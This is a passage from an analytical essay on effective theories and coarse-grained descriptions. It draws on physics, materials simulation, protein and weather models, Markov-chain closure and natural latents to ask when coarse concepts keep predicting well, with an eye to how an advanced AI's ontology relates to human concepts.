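The argument relies on effective field theories having a stated range. Such a theory is accurate for all interactions below some energy per particle, provided that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality (roughly, that widely separated events don't affect each other) hold there. Newton's law of gravity came with no stated range. It turned out to fail when gravity is strong, but as far as anyone knew, it might have failed at high speeds or for antimatter. Experimenters have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts.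 Everyday processes stay below 10⁹ electronvolts, even if we count nuclear reactions in the Sun, and chemical bonds involve only a few electronvolts. For a process at energy *E*, a correction might be of order (*E*/Λ)², where Λ is the energy at which the theory breaks down. With Λ at the tested limit, that correction would be about 10⁻²⁰ at 10 electronvolts.

That leaves new particles and new forces. Carroll uses three kinds of evidence to limit them:

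- **Light particles.** In quantum field theory, any particle that can scatter off an electron can also emerge when an electron meets its antiparticle, a relation called crossing symmetry. The Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN measured the number of neutrino-like particles as 2.984 ± 0.008. The three known neutrinos leave no room for another particle below about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts that interacts as strongly as they do. And neutrinos hardly interact at all: of the 10²¹ or so that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom.
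- **Heavy particles.** A particle above 10¹¹ electronvolts might have escaped the accelerators, but astronomers know roughly how much dark matter there is. That limits such particles to about three per litre.
- **Forces.** Experiments rule out any new force stronger than gravity at ranges above a tenth of a millimetre. At a thousandth of a millimetre, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity and still be only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

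Carroll admits that his argument has loopholes. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it and a cantaloupe doesn't. Quantum measurement outcomes might not be truly random, or the world might not be entirely physical. He doesn't claim to have a proof, but anyone who uses one of these loopholes has to explain how the Core Theory's very well-tested equation should change.

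If Carroll is right, one route to an ontological crisis matters less than it seems to. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent lost track of its goal when it adopted new fundamental physics. A future discovery in fundamental physics might change an agent's ontology, but it would not change what happens to trees or people. However, the argument doesn't show that "tree" or "person" is a good variable. A machine with a very detailed model of a person would mostly use known physics, and Carroll says that understanding particles helps little with psychology or economics. He also doesn't think that physics settles moral questions.

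### Independence from microstates and from microscopic laws

*Whence the Effectiveness of Effective Field Theories?* (Franklin 2018) distinguishes two senses in which a theory can hold "whatever lies beneath". A theory is independent of microstates if its predictions stay correct when the microscopic arrangement of things varies in ways the actual laws allow. It is independent of microscopic laws if it would stay the same had those laws, or their constants, been different.

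A rubber ball illustrates the first sense. Its mass, diameter and springiness are enough to predict its bounce, whatever its molecules are doing. A bag full of balls and tacks is different, because whether it bounces depends on how the contents happen to be lying. (This is close to closure, the property that a coarse description's past predicts its own future as well as the full microscopic past would.)

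Franklin argues that effective theories succeed because they are independent of microstates. The molecules in a ball are arranged differently at every drop, so a theory that was sensitive to their arrangement would need new details each time. But the constants of nature are the same in every experiment, so even if a theory depends on them very sensitively, physicists only have to measure the result once.

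Porter Williams disagrees with him on this point and ties the success of effective theories to naturalness, meaning that low-energy parameters are not very sensitive to high-energy ones. The mass of the Higgs boson seems to violate naturalness. In Williams's example, changing the twentieth decimal place of a parameter like the Higgs mass at 10¹⁹ GeV makes its value at 10⁵ GeV jump by a factor of 10⁸. Williams thinks this sensitivity breaks the "central dogma" that widely separated scales should decouple.

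Franklin replies that the theory still works. The twentieth decimal place doesn't change between experiments, so physicists can measure the Higgs mass, 125 GeV, and use it. Effective theories need the motions at different scales to decouple, but not the parameters.

The cosmological constant, which represents the energy of empty space, is a more severe case. A rough estimate of the energy density from quantum fields grows as Λ⁴. Even with Λ at 10¹¹ electronvolts, which experiments have already tested, the estimate is more than 10⁵⁴ times the observed value, so the mismatch appears within the range where physicists trust their theories. If Λ is the energy at which quantum gravity should matter, the factor is around 10¹²⁰. Franklin's reply still seems to work for prediction, since cosmologists insert the measured value, but there is no generally accepted explanation of why that value is so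 small.

These failures don't seem to undermine Carroll's argument, although he also expects the coefficients in an effective theory to be neither huge nor tiny. The Higgs mass and the cosmological constant are far smaller than expected, whereas unknown physics could disturb chemistry only if a suppressed correction were around 10²⁰ times larger than expected. Experiments also constrain such corrections directly.

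Franklin also disagrees with the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, who explains the success of renormalisable theories by showing that almost any theory looks renormalisable at low energies. Franklin thinks this explains why such theories are common but not why a particular one works, much as a selection panel's rules explain why Olympic runners are fast as a group but not why Usain Bolt is fast. He adds that magnets and fluids are real systems that share one large-scale description, whereas the alternatives that would lead to the same particle theory are mostly hypothetical.

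Franklin's distinction supports predictive survival, because a machine that discovers deeper laws doesn't change them, so human concepts don't need to be independent of those laws. They do need to be independent of microstates, and the explanation from field theory may not account for that. Franklin thinks cell biology has this independence but doubts that calling it renormalisable even makes sense. Each concept, such as "tree" or "harm", therefore has to be checked to see whether it behaves more like the ball or the bag.

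### Does the explanation need infinite systems?

Batterman, who denies that sharp phase transitions reduce to molecular theory, makes a related objection to the renormalisation group. The procedure explains universality by showing that the descriptions of different materials converge on a fixed point, a description that further averaging leaves unchanged. Strictly, they reach it only after infinitely many rounds of averaging, and only an infinite sample has fluctuations of every size. Batterman concludes that these infinities are essential to understanding the large-scale behaviour, in which case a finer theory of real, finite samples would leave something out.

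Crowther objects that this applies only to special cases such as critical points, and that most effective theories don't depend on a fixed point of this kind. Real samples also seem to get close enough to the fixed point. A centimetre of fluid is about 30 million molecules across, so the averaging has to stop after the length scale has doubled about 25 times. By then the slowest-shrinking irrelevant combination is more than a million times smaller than at the start. Batterman could still be right that physicists understand universality best by studying the infinite case, but that concerns explanation, and the predictions for the finite sample would be almost identical.

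### Do effective theories leave room for purpose?

The physicists Luu and Meißner have argued with the cosmologist George Ellis over whether this kind of explanation applies to living things. In *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019), Luu and Meißner defend weak emergence, the view that large-scale facts follow from small-scale ones in principle, even if nobody can do the calculation. Ellis defends strong emergence, which denies this. He had argued in a book that biology can't be reduced to physics because biological explanations refer to purpose. Luu and Meißner answer that an organism's apparent purpose, such as reproducing, may be equivalent to minimising energy in some very complex space of states. They also warn against using terms like "purpose" that may be precise at one level and ill-defined at another.

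Ellis (2020), in *On Effective Field Theories and Emergence*, replies that we should expect new terms at a new level. "Alive" and "dead" mean nothing below the level of the cell, but nobody can state the theory of evolution without them. He also argues that effective theories like Luu and Meißner's can't account for the direction of time or handle broken symmetries, as when a crystal's atoms settle into particular positions although the underlying laws favour none.

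Ellis seems to be wrong about broken symmetry. In *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking*, Luu and Meißner (2020) point out that the standard effective theory of pions (particles that help bind atomic nuclei) is built on a broken symmetry, and that similar theories describe vibrations in crystals. They say they can't answer Ellis's questions about neurons, evolution and election results, but they don't rule out that effective theories might apply there.

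Neither side's argument about purpose is strong. Luu and Meißner offer no calculation to support their suggestion about energy, and living cells stay far from equilibrium by constantly taking in energy, so it isn't obvious what cells would be minimising. Ellis is right that physics has no term for "alive", but that doesn't show that life can't be derived from physics. Physicists derive temperature from molecules, even though a single molecule has no temperature.

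Despite their dispute, Luu and Meißner hold that a good effective theory is as valid as a description in terms of the constituents, and Ellis accepts that every level is equally valid. But for the concept of purpose to have the same standing as Fermi's theory, someone would have to identify the small quantity that corresponds to *E*/*M*_W and use it to estimate the errors. Nobody in this exchange proposes one. Biologists can still find the concept useful, but they have to learn where it fails by trying it.

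## What do multiscale simulations show about where coarse models fail?

Physicists could use Fermi's theory to estimate in advance where it would break down. Most coarse models don't provide such an estimate, so their users find the limits by comparing them with finer models or with experiments. Simulations that join models of different scales compare them within a single calculation.

An engineer who wants to know how silicon cracks can choose among three theories. Continuum elasticity treats the material as a smooth, stretchable substance. It takes little compute, but it has no smallest length, so nothing in it corresponds to a breaking bond. Classical molecular dynamics follows each atom under Newton's laws, calculating the forces with a formula fitted to data. The atoms can separate, but the formula may be unreliable for a bond that is about to break. Quantum mechanics describes the breaking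 bond, but a standard method takes eight times as long when the number of atoms doubles.

Running the models one after another is sometimes enough. *Spanning the Length Scales in Dynamic Simulation* (Abraham, Broughton and colleagues, 1998) describes a chain of calculations from the 1980s that began with the quantum mechanics of several water molecules. The results gave a force formula for simulating many molecules, that simulation gave the viscosity of water, and the viscosity was used to predict the tides in Buzzards Bay, Massachusetts. This works because the tides depend on the molecules only through a few fixed numbers. Fracture is harder to model because stress from the whole slab concentrates at the tip of the crack, and each bond that breaks there changes the stress in the slab. *An Overview of Multiscale Simulations of Materials* concludes that running the models in sequence would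 not be adequate for fracture, so they have to run together.

### A crack in silicon

Abraham and colleagues simulated a thin slab of silicon, about half a micrometre across, with a small notch in the middle. They pulled it apart and used a different theory at each distance from the crack. Their published timings imply very different costs:

| Region | Theory | Size | Processor time per point or atom, per update |
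|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the crack | Continuum elasticity | 516,000 mesh points | 3 microseconds |
| Around the crack | Classical atoms | 1,032,000 atoms | 40 microseconds |
| At the crack tip | Quantum mechanics | 280 atoms | 40,000 microseconds |

The team needed separate rules, which they called handshakes, for the borders between regions. At the outer border, mesh points coincided with atomic positions, and the team averaged the two theories to get the interactions across the border. At the inner border, cutting out a quantum region left atoms with dangling bonds. The team capped these with "silogens", invented silicon atoms that form only one bond. They moved the quantum region along with the crack every ten time steps.

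The slab began to crack when it had stretched by about 1.5%, and the crack soon reached 2,770 metres per second. Stress waves passed from the atoms into the continuum with no visible reflection. Only one of the crack's two tips had a quantum region, but both moved almost identically. Abraham and colleagues took this as evidence that the handshake was reliable. They also thought the rough surfaces left by the crack confirmed a conjecture that rows of atoms in silicon can slip past each other, as in a metal, but too slowly to stop the silicon from shattering.

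That interpretation was wrong. Bernstein, a member of the original team, revisited the work in *Multiscale Simulations of Fracture in Silicon* (2004). In the team's simulations, a crack needed between 8 and 130 joules per square metre to advance. Careful experiments measured about 2.5, close to the minimum needed to create two new surfaces. The extra energy in the simulations went into disorder around a blunt crack tip, but the energy measured in experiments is too low to create that much disorder. Neither the classical force formula nor the team's heavily approximated quantum forces were accurate enough.

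Bernstein then used better quantum forces for 1,000 to 2,000 atoms at the tip, with about 50,000 classical atoms around them. The crack now left an atomically smooth surface and needed almost exactly the minimum energy. So the forces among the atoms at the tip determined whether the whole sample broke cleanly. Bernstein attributes the difference partly to bonds stretching two to three times further before they break in the quantum calculation than in the classical formulas. With the shorter distance, the crack faces an energy barrier at every step and stays stuck until the load is high enough for rows of atoms to slip instead.

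Several reasonable checks had failed to reveal the problem. The classical formula gave almost the same stiffness as the quantum method, up to the strain at which a perfect crystal would fail. A standard criterion based on surface energies predicted that silicon would be brittle under the classical formulas too, but simulations with them showed the opposite. Crack speeds were similar in the good and bad simulations, and Bernstein concludes that speed is not a sensitive test of how a material breaks.

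The philosopher Eric Winsberg uses the 1998 simulation to argue that scientists can build useful models out of theories that contradict each other, since silicon can't be both a continuum and a collection of atoms. Nobody derived the handshakes from quantum mechanics, and silogens are deliberate fictions. Winsberg concludes that philosophers who ask only whether one theory reduces to another will miss much of how scientists relate theories in practice.

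The example is weaker than it looked, because the simulation got the fracture wrong. But its successor supports Winsberg's point about consistency. The 1998 version had a single, well-defined total energy for the whole slab, which kept it stable. Bernstein's version gave that up and agreed better with experiment. It also dropped the continuum region, because the better quantum forces were so slow to compute that a week of computing might cover only six trillionths of a second. Sound travels 24 nanometres through silicon in that time, and classical atoms can easily fill a region of that size.

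### How a molecular model can fit well and still be wrong

Chemists often speed up simulations by replacing groups of atoms with single beads. The ideal energy for an arrangement *R* of the beads is

*U*(*R*) = −*kT* ln Σ *e* to the power −*u*(*r*)/*kT*

where *u*(*r*) is the energy of an atomic arrangement *r*, and the sum runs over all the atomic arrangements that put the beads at *R*. With this choice, the beads take up each arrangement exactly as often as the atoms would. But *U* also reflects how many atomic arrangements there are, and so it changes with temperature.

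Suppose a bead can sit in one of two places. In place A its atoms have one possible arrangement, with zero energy. In place B they have 100 arrangements, each with a fixed energy equal to 4.6*kT* at 300 kelvin. At that temperature the extra arrangements make up for the extra energy, so *U* is the same in both places and the bead spends half its time in each. A chemist who fits *U* at 300 kelvin and then uses it at 350 will still predict an even split, but the atomic model has the bead spending almost twice as long in B as in A. This is a failure of *transferability*, in which a model fitted under one condition gives wrong answers under another.

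Even at 300 kelvin, the model also assigns A and B the same energy, although moving from A to B really absorbs 4.6*kT* of heat. This is a failure of *representability*, meaning that the model reproduces how the particles are arranged but gets another property, such as energy or pressure, wrong.

Both faults occur in models of water. *Non-conformal coarse-grained potentials for water* (2017) tested single-bead models on a slab of liquid with free surfaces, and in two of the models the slab evaporated completely. *Representability problems for coarse-grained water potentials* fitted beads to a more detailed water model so that the spacing between molecules matched. The beads diffused about ten times too fast, and their thermodynamic properties were inconsistent with each other. They still reproduced water's unusual ability to diffuse faster when compressed.

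A coarse model can also be more accurate overall than finer ones. *Water modeled as an intermediate element between carbon and silicon* (2008) introduced mW, a model that represents each water molecule as a single particle with no hydrogen atoms or electric charge. Its energy includes a term that depends on the angles between neighbours, so the particles arrange themselves as if they had hydrogen bonds. Over ten properties, mW did better overall than the most popular atomistic models. Its worst result was for diffusion, which was 2.8 times the measured value, compared with 1.04 to 2.3 times for the atomistic models. Molecules diffuse too fast in mW because it lacks hydrogen atoms, which act as a kind of friction in real water. It also underestimates heat capacity, as any model with fewer moving parts must, because it has fewer ways to store energy.

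Which of these models is best depends on the question. mW is reliable for studying the structure of liquid water, but not how fast a dye spreads through it.

### A protein model that works on new proteins

Machine learning has made coarse models much more transferable. In *Navigating protein landscapes with a machine-learned transferable coarse-grained model*, Charron, Bonneau and colleagues (2025) kept only four or five atoms from each amino acid and left out the surrounding water. They trained a neural network to predict the forces on these atoms, using detailed simulations of 50 small protein domains and about 1,200 pairs of protein fragments. Each step takes longer to compute than a step of an ordinary atomistic simulation, but it covers far more of the protein's motion. In their 2023 preprint, Charron, Musil and colleagues estimated that the model was 30 to 500 times faster overall.

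The test proteins had only 16% to 40% sequence similarity to the training proteins, yet the model folded several of them to nearly the right shape. It also did well on a task unlike any in its training data. The protein fragment PUMA is floppy on its own but coils into a helix when it binds to its partner, MCL-1. In the simulations, PUMA formed a stable helix next to MCL-1 but not alone or next to an unrelated protein. These results are good evidence that the network learned something general about how amino acids interact.

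The model still makes errors of both kinds. For a small protein called BBA, it predicts the correct folded shape but gets the free energy wrong, making that shape less stable than the unfolded state. Proteins that have no fixed shape come out too compact. For mutations of the protein ubiquitin, the predicted changes in stability correlate with experiment at 0.63, with an average error of 1.25 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of folded to unfolded molecules by a factor of about eight. Charron and colleagues also trained the model at a single temperature and don't expect it to work at others, for the same reason that the two-place bead model fails at 350 kelvin. *Temperature transferable Machine Learned Coarse Grained model for proteins* (2026) addresses this problem.

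*An Exploration of Physical and Chemical Representation in Coarse-Grained, Machine-Learned Protein Models* (Pasos-Trejo, Sagresti and Clementi, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing the beads that represent a protein. The choice strongly affected the models' quality, but more detailed models were not always more accurate.

### Hurricanes missing from the training data

The clearest test of a learned regularity outside its original conditions comes from weather forecasting. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, asked whether a model could forecast the strongest tropical cyclones after training only on weaker ones. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.)

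Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. Its training data are a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the team removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, on a scale that runs to 5, along with a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other copies on an equally small set that kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five copies on each version of the data and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hectopascals.

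The control copies forecast these storms about as well as copies trained on everything, so the smaller amount of data was not the problem. The copies trained without strong cyclones forecast storms that intensified for about a day and then stalled, with pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate".

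The usual measures of quality didn't reveal the fault either, because all three versions scored about the same on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones. A test of physical consistency would not have revealed it. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient nearly balances the forces that come from the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation, but within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance whether or not its training data included strong cyclones.

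Training on strong cyclones from other oceans did help. Copies that lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, or only in the North Atlantic, did much better on storms there than copies trained with no strong tropical cyclones at all. The copies lacking western Pacific cyclones matched the fully trained version on 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms. Training on strong storms from outside the tropics made no apparent difference, although their central pressures were just as low. Those storms draw their energy from a different source and have a different relationship between pressure and wind. Performance seems to depend on whether the training data included the same process at comparable strength.

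*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using unmodified models, supports the same conclusion. It studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which brought an average of 60 millimetres of rain to the area around the city in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the storm but less than 33 millimetres of rain. Sun and colleagues attribute the successes to similar storms in other regions in the training data that were at least as strong, and they found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS without those storms would be a more decisive test, but it would be very expensive.

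Newer models forecast cyclones much better, but this doesn't settle whether they can extrapolate. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested recent models on 178 cyclones. One of them, FGN, was more accurate than the leading European physics-based system at locating about 90% of the 2025 storms they could compare. Its predicted peak winds were still too weak, but its wind and pressure varied together almost as they should. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports a model that gives at least a day more warning than leading operational systems, for both path and intensity. Its inputs are far coarser than those of regional physics-based models, which suggests that coarse variables carry a lot of information about a storm's strength. But its developers trained it on a worldwide database of past cyclones. *Physics-based models outperform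 AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* finds that physics-based models still do better on events that break records. A likely reason is that the equations of fluid motion hold in record storms as well as ordinary ones.

### Why there is often no warning

You often can't detect a coarse model's failure from inside the model, because the evidence is in the detail it discards. The two-place bead model has no variable for the number of atomic arrangements, so nothing inside it changes when the temperature rises and its predictions go wrong. Continuum elasticity similarly has no variable for a bond. A model that does well on one property may also do badly on another. *No free lunch for effective potentials* (2010) raises the question of whether other researchers could have predicted that a water model with such accurate structure would do so badly on energy and pressure.

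This makes the proviso in step 4 of the argument from physics harder to meet. A coarse concept still supports accurate forecasts within its regime of validity, but its users may not know when they have left it. People learned most everyday concepts from examples, as FourCastNet learned about storms, and have no formula for the errors. The cyclone results suggest that such a concept could work in an unfamiliar place if familiar processes operate there, but is less reliable for cases more extreme than any of the examples.

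A machine with a finer model would have an advantage here, since it could compare the coarse forecast with a detailed one and find where they differ. That requires knowing where to look and having a fine model that is accurate there. In 1998, Abraham and colleagues knew exactly which atoms mattered and simulated them with quantum mechanics, but their approximate forces still produced the wrong kind of fracture.

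## When does a coarse description stand on its own, and is there only one?

The two-place bead model went wrong at 350 kelvin because its forecasts needed a number that it left out. A coarse description stands on its own if it has closure, meaning that its past predicts its own future as well as the full microscopic past would. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, writes the condition as

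*I*(micro past; macro future) = *I*(macro past; macro future)

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side can't be smaller than the right, because anyone who knows the microscopic past can work out the macroscopic past from it. Any difference between the two sides is predictive information that the coarse-graining has lost.

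Closure is easy to achieve by putting every microstate into a single macrostate. The system is then certain to stay in that macrostate, so no microscopic detail could improve the forecast. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that such a collapse passes any test of mere consistency between levels. A useful coarse description must also keep some distinctions that somebody wants to predict.

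### A test with three microstates

Suppose a system has three microstates, *a*, *b* and *c*. At each time step it changes microstate or stays put, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current microstate, so it is a Markov chain. A coarse-graining puts *a* and *b* into macrostate M and *c* into macrostate N.

If the system moves to N with probability 0.1 per step from either *a* or *b*, knowing that it is in M is enough to calculate its chance of staying there. The chance that it stays in M for ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, whether it started in *a* or *b*.

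Now suppose that *a* moves to N with probability 0.02 and *b* with probability 0.18. Someone who knows only that the system is in M, and thinks *a* and *b* equally likely, still forecasts a 10% chance of leaving at the next step, while someone who can tell *a* from *b* forecasts 2% or 18%. If *a* and *b* never turn into each other, the chance of staying in M for ten steps is 82% from *a* and 14% from *b*. The average is 48%, so a forecast of 10% at every step is wrong even on average. The coarse history also helps with the forecast, because a system that has stayed in M for ten steps is probably in *a*, and its chance of leaving at the next step has fallen to about 4%.

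The everyday concept "healthy" has the same defect. Two people without symptoms may have very different chances of falling ill within a year if one of them has an undetected tumour.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the general condition, which Chakraborty sets out. A coarse-graining is *lumpable* if, for every pair of macrostates, all the microstates in the first have the same total probability of moving to the second. The macrostates then form a Markov chain of their own, wherever the system starts, and they do so only if this condition holds. (The condition concerns forecasts, and *a* and *b* could satisfy it even if one were much worse than the other.)

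Lumpability is hard to satisfy. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten microstates into macrostates. If the transition probabilities are random numbers, only two of these will be lumpable, the one that puts all ten microstates in a single macrostate and the one that gives each its own.

Fast mixing makes up for some failures. Suppose *a* and *b* have the unequal probabilities, but after each step that the system stays in M, it is equally likely to be in *a* or *b*. The chance of staying in M for ten steps is then 38% starting from *a* and 32% starting from *b*, instead of 82% and 14%. Collisions in a gas have a similar effect.

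### How detail can matter and then stop mattering

In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) asks why most scientists can ignore fundamental physics even though the facts they study supervene on it. If matter were not quantum, atoms would be unstable and there would be no animals to study, yet the quantum revolution did not change how ecologists work.

She rejects two common answers. One is that higher-level facts are fully independent of physics, so that after settling all the physics, God could still choose what animals there would be. This contradicts supervenience. The other is that the independence is only apparent, and biologists ignore quantum mechanics because its equations are too hard to solve for a wildebeest.

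Robertson's own answer is that microscopic detail matters until one knows the higher-level facts, and then some of it stops mattering. In the first version of the three-state system, learning that the system is in *a* helps someone who knows nothing about its state, because it rules out *c*. But if they already know that the system is in M, learning that it is in *a* doesn't help them predict macrostates. Philosophers say that M screens off the difference between *a* and *b*.

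Screening off can also be partial. In the second version, with *a* and *b* equally likely, the coarse forecaster has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next macrostate, and learning the microstate removes about 0.06 bits. Robertson thinks that autonomy comes in degrees in this way, and that philosophers were wrong to treat it as all or nothing.

Which explanation is right matters for the argument from physics. If people ignore microscopic detail only because they can't handle it, a machine that can might forecast wildebeest migrations much better by using it. But if the higher-level facts screen off the detail, using it won't improve the forecast, however much computing power the machine has. Robertson makes a good case that screening off happens in thermodynamics. How completely it happens in ecology or psychology is an empirical question that a general account of autonomy can't answer.

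The clearest examples of closure are systems that people built. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe a program that adds two numbers, where the result depends on those numbers and not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They extend closure from prediction to intervention. A level is causally closed if setting its variables guarantees particular outcomes for its other variables. Computer engineers work hard to achieve this. Rosas and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured it in organisms too, since an organism has to control itself and its surroundings, and warming a glass of water is far easier than steering one molecule in it. This is plausible but far from showing that any particular biological concept is closed.

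### How symmetry produces closed descriptions

Closure would be a rare accident if transition probabilities were random. Rosas proposes that symmetry explains why it occurs. His simplest physical example is Paul Ehrenfest's model of a gas, in which particles sit in two connected chambers and at most one of them, chosen at random, switches chambers at each step. The rules are the same for every particle, so exchanging any two leaves the dynamics unchanged. As a result, the number of particles in the left chamber is closed. If two microstates have the same number on the left, each possible future of one matches an equally likely future of the other, with equal numbers on the left at every step.

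Rosas proves this for Markov chains in general. If a group of transformations leaves the dynamics unchanged, and a coarse-graining merges exactly the microstates that these transformations turn into one another, the coarse-graining is closed.

The closed variable can contain far less information than it leaves out. By Chakraborty's formula, the microstate of 100 particles in equilibrium takes 100 bits to specify, while the number of particles on the left takes about 4.4. For as many particles as there are molecules in a litre of air, the figures are 2.5 × 10²² bits and about 38 bits. If you already know the number on the left, the other bits don't help you predict how it will change.

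The saving in computation is just as large. Suppose an observer has a noisy sensor on each of 40 particles and wants to track their positions. A supercomputer would take about 14 days to update the probability of every microstate once, according to Rosas. It would take a few femtoseconds (one femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) to update the probabilities for the number of particles on the left.

The shortcut loses information because the observer keeps only the total number of particles that the sensors place on the left. If one particle's sensor has given "left" fifty times and then gives "right", the last reading is probably a mistake, and someone who tracks each particle separately can correct for it. Rosas acknowledges that the slow method gives better estimates here. Closure means that microscopic detail adds nothing to *exact* knowledge of the macroscopic past, but observers rarely have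 such knowledge.

A coarser variable isn't always easier to predict from its own past. Suppose the observer records only whether more than half of the 40 particles are on the left. A single move can change the answer when 21 are on the left, but it takes at least 15 moves when 35 are. So "mostly on the left" is not closed, although it is a simplified version of a variable that is closed.

Rosas also applies the theorem to Hopfield networks, which are simple neural networks that store patterns and settle into one of them when started from a similar state. He stored the letters G, J and R, in every rotation and reflection, in a network of 20 × 20 neurons. The theory predicts that the overlaps between the network's state and the stored patterns form a closed description, so which pattern the network retrieves depends on these overlaps and not on individual neurons. It also predicts a family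 of coarser closed descriptions. One records only the evidence for each letter, ignoring orientation. Another records the letter and whether it is reflected, but not its rotation. In simulations, these descriptions predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than randomly chosen coarse-grainings of the same size did.

A single system can have many closed descriptions. If half of Ehrenfest's particles are red and half are blue, the number of red particles on the left is closed, and so is the number of blue ones, but neither can be worked out from the other. Some closed variables are ones nobody would bother to name. For example, whether the number of particles on the left is odd or even is closed, because every switch changes it from one to the other. In Chakraborty's version of the model, exactly one particle switches at every step, so odd and even alternate forever, which makes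 this property easier to predict than the number itself.

Symmetry is a good explanation of closure for gases, whose molecules are interchangeable, but not for trees. Exchanging a tree's leaf cells with its root cells would kill it. Rosas notes that symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for closure. In the three-state system, M is closed when *a* and *b* have equal chances of moving to N, even if exchanging them would change the dynamics because *a* often turns into *b* and *b* never turns into *a*. "Tree" could still be closed, or nearly so, but the symmetry theorem gives no reason to expect it.

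### How often closed descriptions exist

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for closed descriptions in a family of toy worlds called elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that all update at each step, according to their own colour and their two neighbours' colours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

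To coarse-grain a rule, Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of equal size and assigned each block a single coarse state, with at least two different blocks sharing a state. They then looked for a rule that governs the coarse states on their own. Running the original rule and then coarse-graining had to give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the coarse rule.

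Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. They don't know whether these rules can be coarse-grained, but they suspect that a search with larger blocks would succeed.

Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. If we merge cells into pairs and record only how many cars are in each pair, we get a closed description with three states, roughly "empty road", "flowing traffic" and "jam". Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, but its large black regions behave simply. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the coarse cells follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from their edges.

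The figure of 240 overstates the power of coarse-graining, because some of the successes are close to trivial. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no general shortcut exists for predicting its details. One of its closed descriptions merges only two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks. Another records only whether a five-cell block alternates white, black, white, black, white. That pattern can never appear after the first step, so this description always predicts that it will be absent.

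A second result from the same work is stronger evidence that closure is common in worlds with simple local rules. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules had a closed description in two colours. There are four possible blocks, so Israeli and Goldenfeld also tested random rules for cells with four colours. Only about one in 16 million of those had a closed description of this type. Rules that apply the same simple recipe everywhere seem far more likely to have closed levels than arbitrary rules, and the known laws of physics are simple and local.

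### When one model's concept must exist in another

The red and blue particles raise a problem for the argument from physics. If one agent tracks only the red particles and another only the blue, each has a perfectly closed description, but neither can translate the other's variable into its own terms. Wentworth and Lorell found a condition that rules this out.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

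- **Mediation:** once Alice knows its value, learning about one part tells her nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out its value.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. For two well-separated cubes of air, each one micrometre on a side, the total energy of the molecules in either cube is enough to estimate the temperature to within about 0.05 °C. Once the temperature is known, knowing the positions and speeds of the molecules in one cube barely helps to predict those in the other.

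By the theorem, if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's variable satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. Given any particular value of Bob's variable, the two parts are independent. But Alice can calculate her variable from either part alone, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Alice's variable has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

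Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that she can recover her variable from Bob's. Bob might use the complete state of the first part as his variable, since this trivially accounts for everything the two parts share. Alice can then be sure of recovering her variable only if the first part determines it. Bob might instead use the second part, so each part alone must determine her variable.

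This explains why the red and blue counts don't translate into each other. The agent who tracks blue particles isn't trying to explain anything about the red ones, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Real variables satisfy the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the translation. Their worked example is a coin with an unknown bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. The exceptions occur when the bias is close to one half, and on average they leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority for someone who sees only the second batch. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias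 can work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. (The majority itself isn't a natural latent. It satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because a batch with 90% heads suggests that the other batch will have about 90% too, and "mostly heads" doesn't convey this.)

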